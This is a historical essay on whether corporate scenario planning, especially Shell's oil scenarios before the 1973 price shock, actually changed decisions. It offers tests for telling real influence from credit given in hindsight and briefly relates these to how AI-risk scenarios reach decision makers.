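# Did corporate scenario planning change decisions? The historical record and its lessons for AI risk

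## What scenario planning is, and how to tell influence from later credit

In scenario planning, planners write several accounts of how the world could develop, and managers check whether their plans would hold up in each. US military analysts began doing this in the 1950s, large companies adopted it from the late 1960s, and consultancies and business schools teach it today. Its best-known user is the oil company Royal Dutch Shell, whose planners presented scenarios of an oil supply crisis to its directors before the price shock of 1973. Many management books say these scenarios prepared the company for the shock, but historians and some former Shell employees doubt it.

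### Scenarios and forecasts

A forecast is a single estimate of what will happen, usually extended from past figures. A scenario is a reasoned story of one way the future could go. It is not meant as a prediction, and it is usually one of a set. There is less agreement beyond these basics. *Defining scenario* (Spaniol, 2018) repeats a complaint from 1991 that few techniques in the study of the future have "given rise to so much confusion", and *The Origins and Evolution of Scenario Techniques in Long Range Business Planning* (Bradfield, Wright and colleagues, 2005) sorts the methods into three main schools.

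In early 1971 the *Harvard Business Review* published a panel of executives' forecasts for the coming decade. The panel expected US inflation to average nearly 4.5 per cent a year and thought no recession was likely to be worse than the mild one of 1960–61. A company could put those forecasts straight into its budget. A scenario writer might instead have started from a cause, such as a decision by oil-exporting countries to hold back production, and followed its effects on fuel prices, wages, interest rates and sales. A manager could use that story to ask which of the company's projects would still be profitable, though it would give no figure to budget for. Prices actually rose by about 7 per cent a year, and the recession that began in 1973 was severe.

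The panel's forecasts survive in a much-cited article by Pierre Wack, the French economist who ran Shell's scenario work from 1971 to 1981. Wack (1985), in *Scenarios*, reprinted them to argue that every manager judges options from a picture of how the world works, built up from experience. He called this picture the "microcosm", now usually called a mental model. During a sabbatical in Japan he noticed that managers at Nippon Steel and at the French steelmaker Usinor saw the steel market differently, and that each group acted rationally given what it saw. Managers fit a forecast into the picture they already have, but Wack wanted scenarios to change that picture, because "unless the corporate microcosm changes, managerial behavior will not change".

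### From nuclear war to the corporate boardroom

Scenario planning came out of nuclear strategy. Herman Kahn joined the RAND Corporation, a think tank that worked for the US military, as a mathematical physicist in 1947. He specialised in Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer runs a problem thousands of times with random numbers and counts how often each result comes up. *How Scenarios Became Corporate Strategies* (Fosbrook 2017), a history that draws on the papers of Kahn's later institute and of several corporate planners, describes how he came to distrust such calculation as a guide to policy. He and his colleague Irwin Mann distinguished statistical uncertainty, which a mathematician can compute, from "real uncertainty", which arises because people start from different assumptions and want different things. More computing power would not settle, for example, how to weigh civilian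 against military deaths.

Kahn wrote scenarios for problems of that second kind. Each described a hypothetical chain of events, showing how a situation could come about step by step and what each party could do at each step to prevent it, divert it or help it along.

In 1961 Kahn left RAND and founded the Hudson Institute with the defence analyst Max Singer and the mathematician Donald Brennan. Its early work was mostly military. In 1964 it opened a Futures Program to companies for a fee of $5,000 to $25,000, and IBM and Lockheed were among the first to join. Kahn's book with Anthony Wiener, *The Year 2000* (1967), became an unexpected bestseller. The book centred on a "surprise-free" world of steady growth and included variations in which countries drew closer together, turned inward or fell into disorder. Kahn and Wiener cautioned that thirty-three years without surprises would itself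 be very surprising. The Hudson Institute's *The Use of Scenarios* similarly treats plausibility as a virtue in a scenario but warns that "history is likely to write scenarios that most observers would find implausible".

By December 1969 the institute was selling the approach more widely through a study of "the future of the corporation", which nearly a hundred companies paid for, including Coca-Cola and General Electric. Shell's planners, including Wack, learned the method at Hudson's seminars. But according to Fosbrook, seven of the eleven studies that Hudson did for the US Office of Civil Defense in 1967 either disappointed their reviewers or needed major revision, so demand for Hudson's work is not proof that it was useful.

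Companies changed the method as they adopted it. Millett (2014), in *Should Probabilities Be Used with Scenarios*, credits the change to Wack and to Ian Wilson of General Electric. Kahn's scenarios were paths leading forward from the present. Wack and Wilson described alternative future states and focused much less on the steps that led to them. Wilson's team gave each future a rough probability, while Wack's team gave none. This matters for judging the work later, because nobody can mark a scenario without a probability as wrong.

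Companies wanted an alternative to their own forecasts. Wack argued that forecasts are roughly right most of the time, so managers learn to rely on them, but that they fail "when they are needed most", at a turning point. In the summer of 1981, the median prediction of five prominent forecasters was that US output would grow by 2.1 per cent in 1982, but it fell by 1.8 per cent. In 1978, a large and well-respected oil company, which Wack does not name, published a forecast range for world oil demand. By 1984, actual demand was far below that range.

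Those failures came after 1973, so they better explain why scenario planning spread than why it began. Fosbrook finds that corporate planners were discontented by the end of the 1960s, before growth faltered. Energy companies had followed growth forecasts into chemicals and nuclear power and ended up with too much capacity. This account calls for some caution, since part of the evidence is a 1982 article by a planning director at Shell's British company.

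### Why influence is hard to prove

Most of what the public knows about scenario planning comes from people who did it for a living. Wack's article appeared twelve years after the oil shock. Another standard account, *Three Decades of Scenario Planning in Shell* (2005), is by Cornelius, Romani and Van de Putte, two of whom were Shell economists at the time. Shell (2013), in a book marking forty years of its scenarios, dated its reputation for the method to the 1973 set.

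Accounts that look independent often share a source. Fosbrook traces the popular Shell story, which presents Wack as a visionary who taught executives to see, to a small circle in the late 1980s. Napier Collyns, a former member of Wack's team, had just helped found the Global Business Network, a consultancy that sold scenarios to companies. He suggested Wack as a subject to a New York business publisher, which commissioned the journalist Art Kleiner to write the piece. Kleiner later retold the story in his own book. He also ghostwrote *The Art of the Long View* for Peter Schwartz and *The Living Company* for Arie de Geus, both former Shell planners, so agreement among the three books is not independent confirmation. Two earlier articles by Shell people, from 1979 and 1980, describe the scenarios as a sensible way to handle uncertain oil supplies and do not mention Wack.

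The scenarios may still have had an effect. Planners with a reputation to protect may be telling the truth, and Fosbrook studied how the story was made more closely than what Shell's managers did with their budgets. But repeating the story adds little evidence that it is true.

Success also gets retold more than failure. A planner who writes four or six different scenarios has a fair chance that one will resemble what happens, and people then remember that one. Companies are remembered selectively in the same way. Wilson's first project at General Electric was finished before Wack's, but Wack made the method famous, at a company that came through the 1970s well. Fosbrook points out that General Electric's market share fell steeply in the 1980s despite its scenarios, and that the Global Business Network failed to foresee the collapse of the technology bubble in 2000. Cabanes, Roger and Doganova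 (2023) still repeat the favourable version in *Case study*, writing that when the oil crisis came, "Shell was ready to act".

A harder problem is that a firm might have done the same thing without scenarios. Cabanes and colleagues mention a study in which BP, Shell's British rival, expected OPEC, the oil exporters' organisation, to restrict supply on purpose. If other oil companies could reach the central idea by ordinary analysis, Shell's reaching it through scenarios is weaker evidence that the scenarios made a difference. Companies may also write scenarios for purposes other than their own decisions. In *Ghost in a Shell*, Andersson (2021) argues that Shell used them to answer OPEC and the Club of Rome, a group of industrialists and scientists who warned of limits to growth, on how scarce oil was.

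### Four tests and four verdicts

Four questions help separate influence from later credit, meaning influence people attribute to a scenario only after events make it look right. The questions apply to cases as different as Shell's oil scenarios and AI 2027, a 2025 scenario of very rapid AI progress that reached government officials.

1. Is there a document dated before the event? Memory sharpens vague warnings, so the scenario has to survive in the form in which its audience met it. The whole set matters, including the futures that did not happen.
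2. Is there a named decision, with a date and a decision maker? "Management became more alert" does not count. A cancelled refinery does, and so does a refusal to cancel one. The decision must also come after the scenario, since planners sometimes write a story to justify what their directors have already chosen.
3. Is there evidence linking the two that does not come only from people with a stake in the story? Minutes that cite the scenario would do, or a letter from an official who heard it presented. Interested witnesses are still worth hearing, above all when they testify against themselves. Wack admitted that after the 1972 presentations no more than a third of Shell's critical decision centres were really acting on what they had heard.
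4. Did comparable organisations without scenarios act differently? Clean comparisons are scarce. Nearly a hundred companies paid for Hudson's corporate study, and Fosbrook reports that Exxon was already working with the conclusions of *The Year 2000* when Shell set up its own long-term studies.

The second test, which asks for a particular decision, still applies if the purpose of scenario planning is to change managers' mental models. Wack himself held that behaviour follows from the microcosm, so a real change in the microcosm should eventually show up in something that managers did. If it never does, outsiders can't tell whether the scenarios changed how managers saw the world or were only well presented.

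A scenario changed a decision if it meets the first three tests and the fourth gives no sign that the same decision would have been made anyway. Where no fair comparison exists, a strong paper trail can still support this verdict, with less confidence. A scenario changed only attention or language if people discussed it, borrowed its terms or commissioned further studies, but no decision can be traced to it. It merely gained credit if the claim of influence rests on later accounts, while records from the time show that the decision had other causes or was never made.

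The last verdict, that the matter cannot be known, is easy to confuse with "credit only". Which one applies depends on the records. Missing evidence counts against a claim when the files are open and someone has searched them, but it counts for much less when the files are closed, as company files often are. Fosbrook worked through hundreds of boxes of Hudson's papers and concluded that a study of how corporations actually used their scenarios would need documents that the companies keep closed.

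### Sceptical and captured decision makers

A scenario can fail to influence decision makers because they are sceptical or because they are captured. Sceptical decision makers do not believe that the risk is real or near. Captured decision makers have roles, incentives or sources of information that give them something to lose by acting on a warning, even if they believe it. For example, a refinery manager who thinks oil will stay cheap is sceptical, while one who expects the price to jump but whose promotion depends on finishing the new refinery is captured. Many people are partly both, and those who would lose by acting on a belief have a reason not to examine it closely.

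Whether scenarios change decisions matters for AI risk, meaning large-scale harm from advanced AI through misuse, accident or loss of human control. Researchers now write scenarios to influence executives and officials, some of whom doubt the danger while others would lose something by acting on it.

A sceptic and a captured official look the same from outside because neither acts on a warning. If better evidence persuades the sceptic, they have no further reason to hold back, whereas a captured official may accept the warning, repeat its language in speeches and still leave every plan unchanged. When the record shows that a warning changed what decision makers paid attention to but not what they decided, capture is one explanation to check. Another is that they believed the warning, weighed the drawbacks of preparing too early and reasonably chose to wait.

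## Shell's oil scenarios before the 1973 price shock

Wack's 1985 article about his own project is the fullest account of how Shell's planners worked up to October 1973. Three other sources provide a check on it. The historian Turnbull (2022) drew on Wack's papers and British government files for *'No Solution to the Immediate Crisis'*. Jefferson (2022), who joined Shell as chief economist in January 1974, quotes its scenario books by page in *A History of Energy and Societal Scenarios for a World in Transition*. Wilkinson and Kupers (2013), who had both worked at Shell, interviewed almost every surviving veteran of the scenario work for *Living in the Futures*. These sources broadly support Wack's account of what the planners argued, but not several of his dates or his account of how much of the thinking was his.

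### Planning for more of the same

In 1965 Shell introduced the Unified Planning Machinery, a computer system that planned every stage of the business from the oil well to the petrol station. Its plans covered six years, the first in detail and the rest in outline. Turnbull describes it as an econometric model that projected past trends forward, so it could not anticipate an event like the founding of OPEC in 1960. Wack thought that managers had unconsciously designed it for a world of "more of the same", which fairly described the oil market in the 1950s and early 1960s.

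Six years was also too short a horizon for the largest decisions. A new oil facility typically took about five years to bring into service and fifteen to pay off, so the return on a refinery that Shell approved in 1967 depended on the market of the late 1970s and early 1980s.

Also in 1965, Jimmy Davidson, who ran economics and planning for Shell's exploration and production division, asked a company veteran named Ted Newland to start a programme of long-term studies. Newland told Wilkinson and Kupers that he was put in a cubicle on the 18th floor and told to think about the future, with no real indication of what anyone wanted from him. In 1967 Davidson became head of Group Planning, Shell's new central planning department, and Newland joined him there.

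That December Newland's group finished a study of energy up to the year 2000. According to Turnbull, Newland calculated that the world would need another 110 million barrels of oil a day by then, and he doubted the industry could supply them without provoking geopolitical conflict. He expected the producing countries to become more assertive and perhaps to nationalise their oil, and he encouraged Shell to move into coal and nuclear power.

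In Wack's retelling, the Year 2000 work showed that expansion "simply could not continue" and that power in the oil market would pass from buyers to sellers, with sudden jumps in price. The 1967 text was less definite. Fosbrook quotes it as placing a downturn in oil's growth "at or soon after the end of the century". *Ghost in a Shell* reports that the study described two contrasting worlds. In the "Belle Epoque", growth continued, no general shortage of raw materials appeared and multinational companies dominated trade. In the "World of Internal Contradictions", governments controlled the market and the big oil companies died out as the coal companies had before them. Wack's summary includes the warning but omits the Belle Epoque. The 1967 study is therefore evidence that Shell's planners saw a shift of power to producers as possible, but not that they expected a shock in the 1970s.

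Shell next asked a dozen of its largest operating companies and business sectors to look fifteen years ahead, in an exercise called Horizon Year Planning. Wack, then at Shell Française, tried Herman Kahn's scenario method on two uncertainties. France might have a lot of natural gas or a little, and its government might keep the rules that favoured its national oil companies or liberalise the market to comply with European Community policy. Combining these outcomes gave four scenarios.

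The four scenarios disappointed Wack. Working out each one as fully as a normal Shell plan would have almost quadrupled the work. Worse, they pointed to obvious strategies that conflicted with one another, and nothing in the exercise helped a manager choose between them. Wack later used the term "first-generation" for scenarios like these, which put numbers on uncertainties that everyone already knew about. But by studying how the uncertainties affected each other, he saw that some outcomes could not happen and that others were close to certain.

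The Horizon studies across the company agreed on the following argument:

- Oil companies would soon have almost no spare production capacity.
- The Middle East, and the Gulf in particular, would therefore have to supply whatever extra oil the world wanted.
- Doing so would run down its reserves quickly in relation to its output.
- The Gulf countries would not let that happen. They would limit production to make their one valuable resource last, and could dominate the energy market for ten or fifteen years.
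- Only something close to a worldwide depression would keep demand low enough to prevent this.

Before Wack moved to London in 1971, Shell already had most of the case he later presented to its directors. This supports Davidson, who told Jefferson in a 2011 email that the scenarios were "not a one man show".

### The four scenarios of 1971

Even among the planners, few imagined how high prices could go. Jefferson cites a Group Planning paper of January 1971 that included a section on scenario writing but contained no price above $2.75 a barrel for 1975, or above $3.50 for 1985. He says he suggested $10 to $12 to Sir David Barran, chairman of Shell's British parent company. That was close to the price oil later reached, but his account relies on his own memory and needs the same caution as Wack's.

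Newland and a colleague, Henk Alkema, wrote the first oil-price scenarios, which by Wilkinson and Kupers' account reached senior executives by mid-1971. Davidson recruited Wack at about that time to get top management interested in them. The set that Wack describes had four scenarios:

- **Scenario I** was surprise-free. The planners lifted it almost whole from the Unified Planning Machinery so that managers would find their own expectations in the set. Wack thought managers would reject a set in which every future looked alien to them.
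- **Scenario II** had the producing governments tripling their "take", the revenue they collected on each barrel, when they renegotiated the Tehran Agreement with the oil companies in 1975. Economic growth and oil demand then fell.
- **Scenario III** had economies growing at half the rate of Scenario I, with more protectionism and people placing more value on leisure. Weak demand limited the rise in oil prices.
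- **Scenario IV** had coal and nuclear power taking business from oil.

According to Turnbull, a June 1971 presentation had only three scenarios. But Jefferson gives the title of a fourth, and Wilkinson and Kupers date the first formal round to November, so the planners may have added one between June and November.

Wack reports that the set led to no strategic thinking or action. Turnbull agrees that it did little to stir executives, but his source on this point is a biography of Wack, so his account is not really independent of Wack's. Davidson, by contrast, recalled that Newland's early work led to Shell's investments in coal and nuclear power, a claim that is part of the dispute over what the scenarios changed.

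The managers' reaction to the 1971 scenarios, as Wack put it, was "So what!" He did not blame this on fear of uncertainty, since they regularly decided whether to risk $5 million or $50 million on drilling for oil that might not be there. For those decisions, they had geological theory, survey data and comparisons with similar rock formations, and they could spread the risk over many wells. The scenarios described four possible worlds but gave the managers nothing to judge them with.

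### What the producers would want

To give managers a basis for judgment, the planners studied the interests of the people who would decide how much oil reached the market. They examined the exporting countries one at a time, starting with how much oil each had and how much money it could use.

Iran needed revenue, but its oil would not last. The planners estimated that for five years companies would find more oil in Iran than they pumped, and that over the next five they would find less. The reserve-production ratio, the number of years that known reserves would last at the current rate of output, fell steeply under all four scenarios. A government in that position would do better to stop expanding production and ask for a higher price, and might even cut output. Wack stressed that this had nothing to do with hostility to the West: "If we were Iranian, we would behave the same way."

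By the oil companies' own reasoning, Saudi Arabia, which had plenty of oil, would be producing 20 million barrels a day by 1985. In every scenario except the low-growth one, that would bring in more money than the Saudi government could usefully spend. It would have to put the surplus in foreign banks, where inflation and currency devaluations would reduce its value, while oil left in the ground would keep its value. In February 1972, an oil trade newsletter quoted Sheikh Yamani, the Saudi oil minister, making this argument. His remark is good evidence that Shell's planners had understood Saudi thinking, but rival companies could have read it too.

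The planners then sorted the exporters by their reserves and their "absorptive capacity", the ability to spend oil income productively. Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and Abu Dhabi had large reserves but little absorptive capacity, while Algeria, Venezuela and Indonesia could spend all they earned but had limited reserves. Wack concluded that no country had both ample reserves and ample absorptive capacity, so none had both the means and the motive to keep raising output. He remarked that if Indonesia, with its large population and great need for money, had owned Saudi Arabia's reserves, the growth in Scenario I might have been possible.

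Meanwhile the importing countries were buying more oil every year. The annual increase had been about a million barrels a day for many years, then rose to about two million, and forecasters expected it to be much larger by the mid-1970s. US oil production had peaked. Natural gas had covered the growth in American energy demand, but its output levelled off in 1972 because regulation held down the price. Nuclear plants were coming into service too slowly, and the expectation of nuclear power had discouraged investment in coal. Japan's economy was growing by 11 or 12 per cent a year, and its oil demand by some 20 per cent.

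Wack used the term "predetermined element" for a consequence that past events have already set in motion but that is not yet visible. In his example, if very heavy monsoon rain falls on the upper Ganges, a flood will reach Rishikesh within two days, Allahabad three or four days after that, and Benares two days later. The flood is predictable because the rain has already fallen. In the oil market, import demand was rising and exporters had little reason to meet it, so the planners treated a disruption as settled, but its date, the size of the price rise and the reactions of governments as uncertain.

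Wack's argument about oil was weaker than his flood analogy implied. Water has to run downhill, but a government can choose to sell more oil than its finances require, for example to please an ally that protects it. The import figures for 1973 onwards also came from the consensus forecast, the kind of projection Wack distrusted. The reasoning showed only that if demand grew as the oil companies expected, the exporters would probably refuse to supply it. This was still a serious problem for Shell, because its investment plans depended on that growth.

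According to *Ghost in a Shell*, Shell's planners also saw the exporters' different needs as a way to divide OPEC's members. If so, the scenarios were partly a strategy for dealing with OPEC, and Wack's account of them as a way to help managers see their situation clearly is incomplete.

### The two families of September 1972

Between the 1971 presentation and the next one, Wack and his colleagues went to a monastery at Lurs, in the south of France. Fosbrook mentions it as an example of the planners' weeklong retreats in secluded places, where they could reflect and talk without interruption. According to Turnbull, Wack and Newland decided at Lurs to keep senior executives frustrated for four or five days, until the tension reached a breaking point, because Wack believed this would help them see the logic of the scenarios. Turnbull also reports that the crisis scenario interested the executives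 most. He relies on later books and articles for the episode, and neither account shows whether the method made any difference.

In September 1972 the planners presented six new scenarios to Shell's top management. Three of them, the A family, included a break in oil supply around the 1975 renegotiation. The other three, the B family, assumed there would somehow be enough oil.

| Scenario | What happens | What the planners thought of it |
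|---|---|---|
| A1 | Supply is disrupted and private companies deal with the shortage | Likely family |
| A2 | Supply is disrupted and governments step in to manage energy | Likely family |
| A3 | Supply is disrupted, nobody finds a solution, and an energy crisis follows | Likely family |
| B1 | Some ten years of low economic growth keep demand within supply | Implausible: a boom was starting, and governments would not accept the unemployment |
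| B2 | Producers and consumers compromise, and consumers cut their oil use at once | An artificial case, useful for testing strategies |
| B3 | Oil supply grows as fast as demand | Possible only with "three miracles" |

B3 came closest to what most Shell managers believed. Wack summed up their outlook as "explore and drill, build refineries, order tankers, and expand markets". The planners assumed for the sake of argument that the managers were right and worked out what else would have to be true.

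One miracle was finding enough oil. By 1985 the world would need 24 million barrels a day from Saudi Arabia, 13 million from Africa and 6 million from Alaska and Canada. Shell's exploration staff estimated a 30 per cent chance of finding the necessary reserves in each oil province, but very little chance of finding them in all the provinces. Wack does not give the number of provinces, but if there were three and the chances were independent, the combined probability would be 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or less than 3 per cent.

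The scenario also needed a political miracle, in which exporters would use up their reserves as fast as consumers wanted, and countries that could not spend the money would leave it in banks to lose value. It assumed Saudi output of 24 million barrels a day, although the planners had already decided that no Saudi government could justify even 20 million.

The last miracle was years of good luck. The industry had always had spare capacity to draw on in earlier crises, but in B3 it would have none, so there could be no war in the Middle East, natural disaster, or unexpected peak in demand during the whole period.

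B3 was harder for managers to dismiss as just another opinion than a planner's prediction of a crisis, because it started from their own view. The odds against that view came from exploration colleagues they had reason to trust. To keep believing in steady expansion, managers would have had to defend all three miracles.

A sceptical director could have objected that the scenarios were rigged, since the planners had designed half of them to fail. Wilkinson and Kupers write that Shell has generally avoided expressing a preference for one scenario over another, but in 1972 the planners clearly had a preference and used the scenarios to argue for a conclusion they had already reached. Wack himself later found the set clumsy, with far too many scenarios and no memorable names.

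Shell circulated the six scenarios internally in a book that Jefferson dates to January 1973 and Turnbull to late 1972. Turnbull could not find the book among Wack's papers and worked from a later summary, so Jefferson's page references are better evidence of its contents. All three A scenarios had breaks in oil price and availability before 1980. The highest price in the book, in the "Energy Crisis" scenario, was $6.15 a barrel, a little over half of what oil cost in early 1974. So Shell had a written warning of a supply crisis months before one happened, but the date in it was about two years late and the price was much too low.

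### A third of the decision centres

According to Wack, the presentation held the directors' attention mainly because the B family of scenarios invalidated assumptions that many of them had relied on. The directors decided to use scenario planning in the central offices and the larger operating companies, and to warn the governments of the main oil-importing countries informally. The large refining and marketing companies were told to test their strategies against two of the A scenarios, with B2 as a check.

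The planners then presented the scenarios to the next level of management in unusually long meetings, and the audience was appreciative. Managers who had sat through forecasts and tables of numbers under the old system were now discussing why the oil market might change, and Wack's team believed it had won over a large share of them.

Over the following months it found that at most a third of the critical decision centres were preparing for the A scenarios. Wack does not say what counted as a decision centre or how anyone measured this, so the figure is best read as an insider's rough estimate. The admission goes against his interest, but it also suits his article, in which an early failure leads to a better method.

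He compared studies of the future to a vacuum cleaner, which he said is only 40 per cent effective and otherwise produces heat and noise. He thought studies that warn of an economic disruption are even less effective.

His explanation was that the scenarios had not changed the managers' microcosm, their picture of the business. If that picture shows oil demand growing forever, the idea of delaying a refinery hardly occurs to them. Evidence about the outside world can be accurate and interesting without changing that picture.

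So Wack changed the aim of the work. Until then the planners had tried to write scenarios that would not embarrass them when compared with later events. Now they wanted managers to question their own picture of the oil business and build a new one. The planners could supply the material, but the managers had to do the rebuilding, and would do it only if the scenarios dealt with something that already worried them. Wilkinson and Kupers quote a comparison he liked: you put the bread in front of the goldfish, but not so far in front that it can't reach it. In Art Kleiner's profile in strategy+business, Wack likened the planner to "the eyes of the pack" among hunting wolves. If the pack misses a signal, the planner should check whether he is still in front of the pack.

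Wack may have made the sequence of events look neater in hindsight. Most of his article presents the theory as the reason for the 1973 redesign. Yet he also concedes that the team "didn't fully comprehend" at the time how closely scenarios had to fit managers' concerns, and that the fit came partly from events in 1973.

### The redesign of 1973

By early 1973 the world economy was growing faster than at any time since the Korean War, which ruled out low growth. B3 still needed its miracles, and conversations with governments had convinced the planners that importing countries would react only after a crisis, which ruled out the early cooperation of B2. So the planners dropped the B family and put the disruption into the surprise-free scenario, as something that would happen at an unknown date. Wack pictured Shell in a canoe on a calm stretch of river, with rapids around the bend and an unfamiliar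 landscape beyond them.

The scenarios also described how the crisis would unfold. They held that no country could develop alternative fuels before the 1980s, even with a wartime effort. Higher prices would not increase oil production for some years, because exporters earning more per barrel would have less reason to pump more. The planners expected governments to respond differently, with West Germany relying more on the market and France more on state control.

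In May 1973 Group Planning also issued a 38-page paper on how the oil market could affect the world economy. According to Jefferson, Guy Jillings wrote most of the paper, which proposed a single scenario and called it "an extreme assumption". Jefferson first finds the name "the Rapids" in a book of October 1974, which would date the name a year later than Wack does.

Earlier presentations had given every manager the same picture. According to Wack, in 1973 the planners told different parts of the company how the crisis would affect them. Exploration and production managers heard that they would soon lose most of their concessions and mining rents, the traditional source of their profits. Refining, shipping and marketing managers heard that their industry would soon become a low-growth one. Oil demand had always grown faster than the economy, so if a company built one refinery too many, demand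 would catch up in a year or two. After the crisis, demand would grow more slowly than the economy, and the same mistake would keep costing money.

Many executives were still reluctant to hold back refineries and tankers during a boom, in a company that Wack described as "having an affair with expansion". Some of them may have accepted that a crisis would come but doubted that it would come soon. The planners wrote two phantom scenarios for these executives, in which the disruption arrived 5 or 15 years late. The planners regarded both as illusions. They thought only two events could cause such a delay, and expected neither: the discovery of reserves on the scale of the Middle East's in a country able to spend the income, or the seizure of the oil producers by the importing countries.

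Managers could use the phantom scenarios to measure regret, which is the loss from a choice compared with the best choice for the future that actually came. The scenarios delayed the disruption by five years, the time it took to bring a new facility into service, or by fifteen, the time it took to pay it off. If the disruption came five years late, a refinery cancelled in 1973 would otherwise have opened in 1978, just as demand stalled, and the manager would have little to regret. If it came fifteen years late, the refinery would have paid for itself by 1988, and cancelling it would have been an expensive mistake. Managers could therefore work out how late the crisis would have to be before preparing for it became a bad decision, instead of arguing about whether it was near. Wack gives no figures for the regret, so it is unclear how many managers did the calculation.

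Because nobody knew when the oil shock would come, the planners also simulated it happening before, during and after a downturn. These simulations led them to prepare for a much deeper recession than they would otherwise have expected.

Wack judged that the 1973 scenarios succeeded where the earlier ones had failed, because they met managers' deepest concerns. He gives no new figure for decision centres to compare with the previous year's one-third. The redesigned scenarios also had little time to take effect before Arab producers cut their output in October 1973. If any managers still had doubts, Wack wrote, "the events of October soon made them believers". The same events persuaded managers at companies that had never seen a Shell scenario. One of the planners told Wilkinson and Kupers that everybody inside Shell congratulated the team on getting it right, and that the planners answered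 that they were not forecasters.

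## Did the scenarios change what Shell did?

In their preface to Wack's 1985 article, the editors claimed that Shell's managers had been ready for the 1973 oil crisis, though not for its timing. If they were, that readiness should show in what Shell built, bought or cancelled. Insiders and later writers have credited the scenarios with better refineries, restraint in building new refineries and tankers, more independence for Shell's national companies, and a move into coal, metals and nuclear power. Jefferson adds a decision about chemicals in 1975. The evidence for these claims is uneven, and the best-supported one concerns an investment that failed.

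### What managers had seen before October 1973

A scenario can only have changed a decision if managers saw it before deciding, and Shell's most famous scenario is hard to date. Wack calls the 1973 scenarios "the Rapids". Other writers date the name, or the work behind it, anywhere from 1971 to 1975. The 1975 date comes from Art Kleiner's profile of Wack, *The man who saw the future* (strategy+business, 2003).

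| Source | Date for the Rapids | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Wack | 1973 | His own account, published twelve years later |
| *Ghost in a Shell* | Work began in 1971 | Wack's second 1985 article and a Group Planning review of 1976 |
| Turnbull | No date for the name | Takes the river diagram for the 1972 presentation from the October 1974 scenario book |
| Jefferson | October 1974 | The scenario books, which he cites by title and page; he credits the name to his colleague Gareth Price |
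| strategy+business | 1975 | None given |

Jefferson has the best evidence for the name, but it matters more when managers received the argument behind it. The January 1973 book and the May 1973 paper both warned of a supply crisis. Wilkinson and Kupers add that two further scenarios, on the likelihood of an energy shortage, came nine months after the January set, which would be October, the month the crisis began. But elsewhere in the same article they write that the embargo followed the later 1973 scenarios by some months. If the October date is right, Wack's redesigned scenarios came too late to affect anything Shell did before the shock.

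The price in the documents also differs from the price in the legend. Kleiner writes that during 1972 and early 1973 the planners warned that oil could go from $2 a barrel to as much as $10. The highest price in the January 1973 book was $6.15, and the closest match to $10 is the guess that Jefferson, then outside Shell, remembers giving Barran. *How to Make Scenario Planning Stick* (Schoemaker and Phadnis, 2026) still credits one scenario with anticipating a tripling of the oil price. That fits $6.15 if oil started at about $2, but the price actually quadrupled.

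Wack also claimed that the 1973 simulations had led Shell to prepare for an unusually deep recession. Jefferson, who arrived in January 1974, found the growth and inflation estimates then circulating too optimistic. He writes that the shock hit output and inflation harder than Shell's operating companies had expected. Many people at Shell, including his colleagues on the scenario team, also wrongly thought the exporting countries would have serious trouble investing their surplus income. Jefferson may be remembering himself as wiser than his colleagues, but if he is right, Shell's preparation for the economic effects had not gone far.

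### Refineries and tankers

Distilling crude oil leaves a heavy residue, which refiners sell cheaply as fuel for power stations and factories. Conversion units can break this residue down into petrol and diesel, which are worth more. The scenarios gave Shell a reason to want such units, because if oil became expensive, power stations and factories could switch to coal or nuclear power, while cars and lorries had no ready substitute. Accounts of Shell's response link its refinery upgrades to Jan Choufoer, a Shell refining executive.

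The reasoning is sound, but there is little evidence of the decision. Wack does not mention Choufoer and gives no project, date or sum. He writes that Shell's companies had generally aimed for a higher share of conversion than their competitors, successfully, before the scenarios. He cites this policy as an example of a single strategy that would no longer suit every country, because the shock would affect each one differently. By his account, then, the scenarios gave managers a reason to question a uniform upgrading policy they already had, and were later credited with the policy itself. Choufoer may have used the scenarios to speed up the work in particular countries, but confirming this would require Shell's refinery budgets for those years.

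Shell reportedly slowed its building of refineries and tankers while its rivals carried on. Kleiner writes that, despite resistance, Shell restored many "commonsense, mundane frugalities" it had lost during the growth of the 1950s and 1960s. Neither he nor Wack names a refinery or tanker that Shell cancelled.

Only cuts made in the nine months or so before October 1973 would show that the scenarios had given Shell a lead, because after that any oil company could see that demand had changed. A refinery took about five years from approval to opening, so cancelling one in the summer of 1973 would have saved some construction money but could have done little to put Shell in the "enviable position" that Kleiner says it held when the crisis came.

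Comparing Shell's refinery approvals and tanker orders from January to September 1973 with those of Exxon and BP would largely settle whether the scenarios restrained investment. Wack, Kleiner, and Wilkinson and Kupers do not provide this comparison, and without it nobody outside the company can know. Wack estimated that at most a third of the decision centres were preparing for a crisis, which suggests that any restraint was patchy.

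### How Shell ran itself

Wack argued that Shell should decentralise because governments would react to a shock in different ways, and a manager in London could not write one plan for every country. He states that Shell did decentralise further and that this helped it adjust faster to later turbulence.

Wack gives no date and describes no particular change. He also says that Shell was already more decentralised than the other large oil companies. Wilkinson and Kupers describe a group with two parent companies, two headquarters, no chief executive and highly autonomous national companies. Fosbrook links decentralisation to the diversification of the 1960s. So most of what Wack attributes to the scenarios was in place before them.

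Shell's decentralised structure may have shaped its use of scenarios, rather than the reverse. Wack feared that independent managers who saw the world differently would produce "management anarchy", and he valued the scenarios as a common language for them. Wilkinson and Kupers likewise describe the scenarios as a kind of glue for the group. A company run from one head office would have had less need for a common language. The scenarios merely got credit for the decentralised structure, and the extra step that Wack mentions is too vague to check.

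In 1972, Shell's directors adopted scenario planning for the central offices and larger companies. A year later, Shell recommended the method to the whole group and began phasing out its older system, the Unified Planning Machinery. The planners' work clearly contributed to that decision, but so did the old system's poor forecasts. However, replacing a planning method does not show that managers then made different investments.

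### General Atomic

In 1973 Shell bought half of Gulf General Atomic, the nuclear business of the American oil company Gulf. The business had developed a high-temperature gas-cooled reactor. Jefferson traces the purchase to Shell's 1971 scenario work, in which planners thought higher oil prices would encourage the development of coal and nuclear power. Davidson supports this account, recalling that Newland's work led Shell to invest in both coal and nuclear power.

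Coal and nuclear power gained market share in Scenario IV of the 1971 set, but Jefferson reports that total energy demand in that scenario was 22 per cent lower than in two of the others and 15 per cent lower than in the third. The larger share was therefore a modest prospect. A fuel with 20 per cent of the market in the two high-demand scenarios would have needed nearly 26 per cent in Scenario IV to sell the same amount. Some people at Shell were also warning in 1971 that reactors took a long time to build and that safety and grid connection would cause problems.

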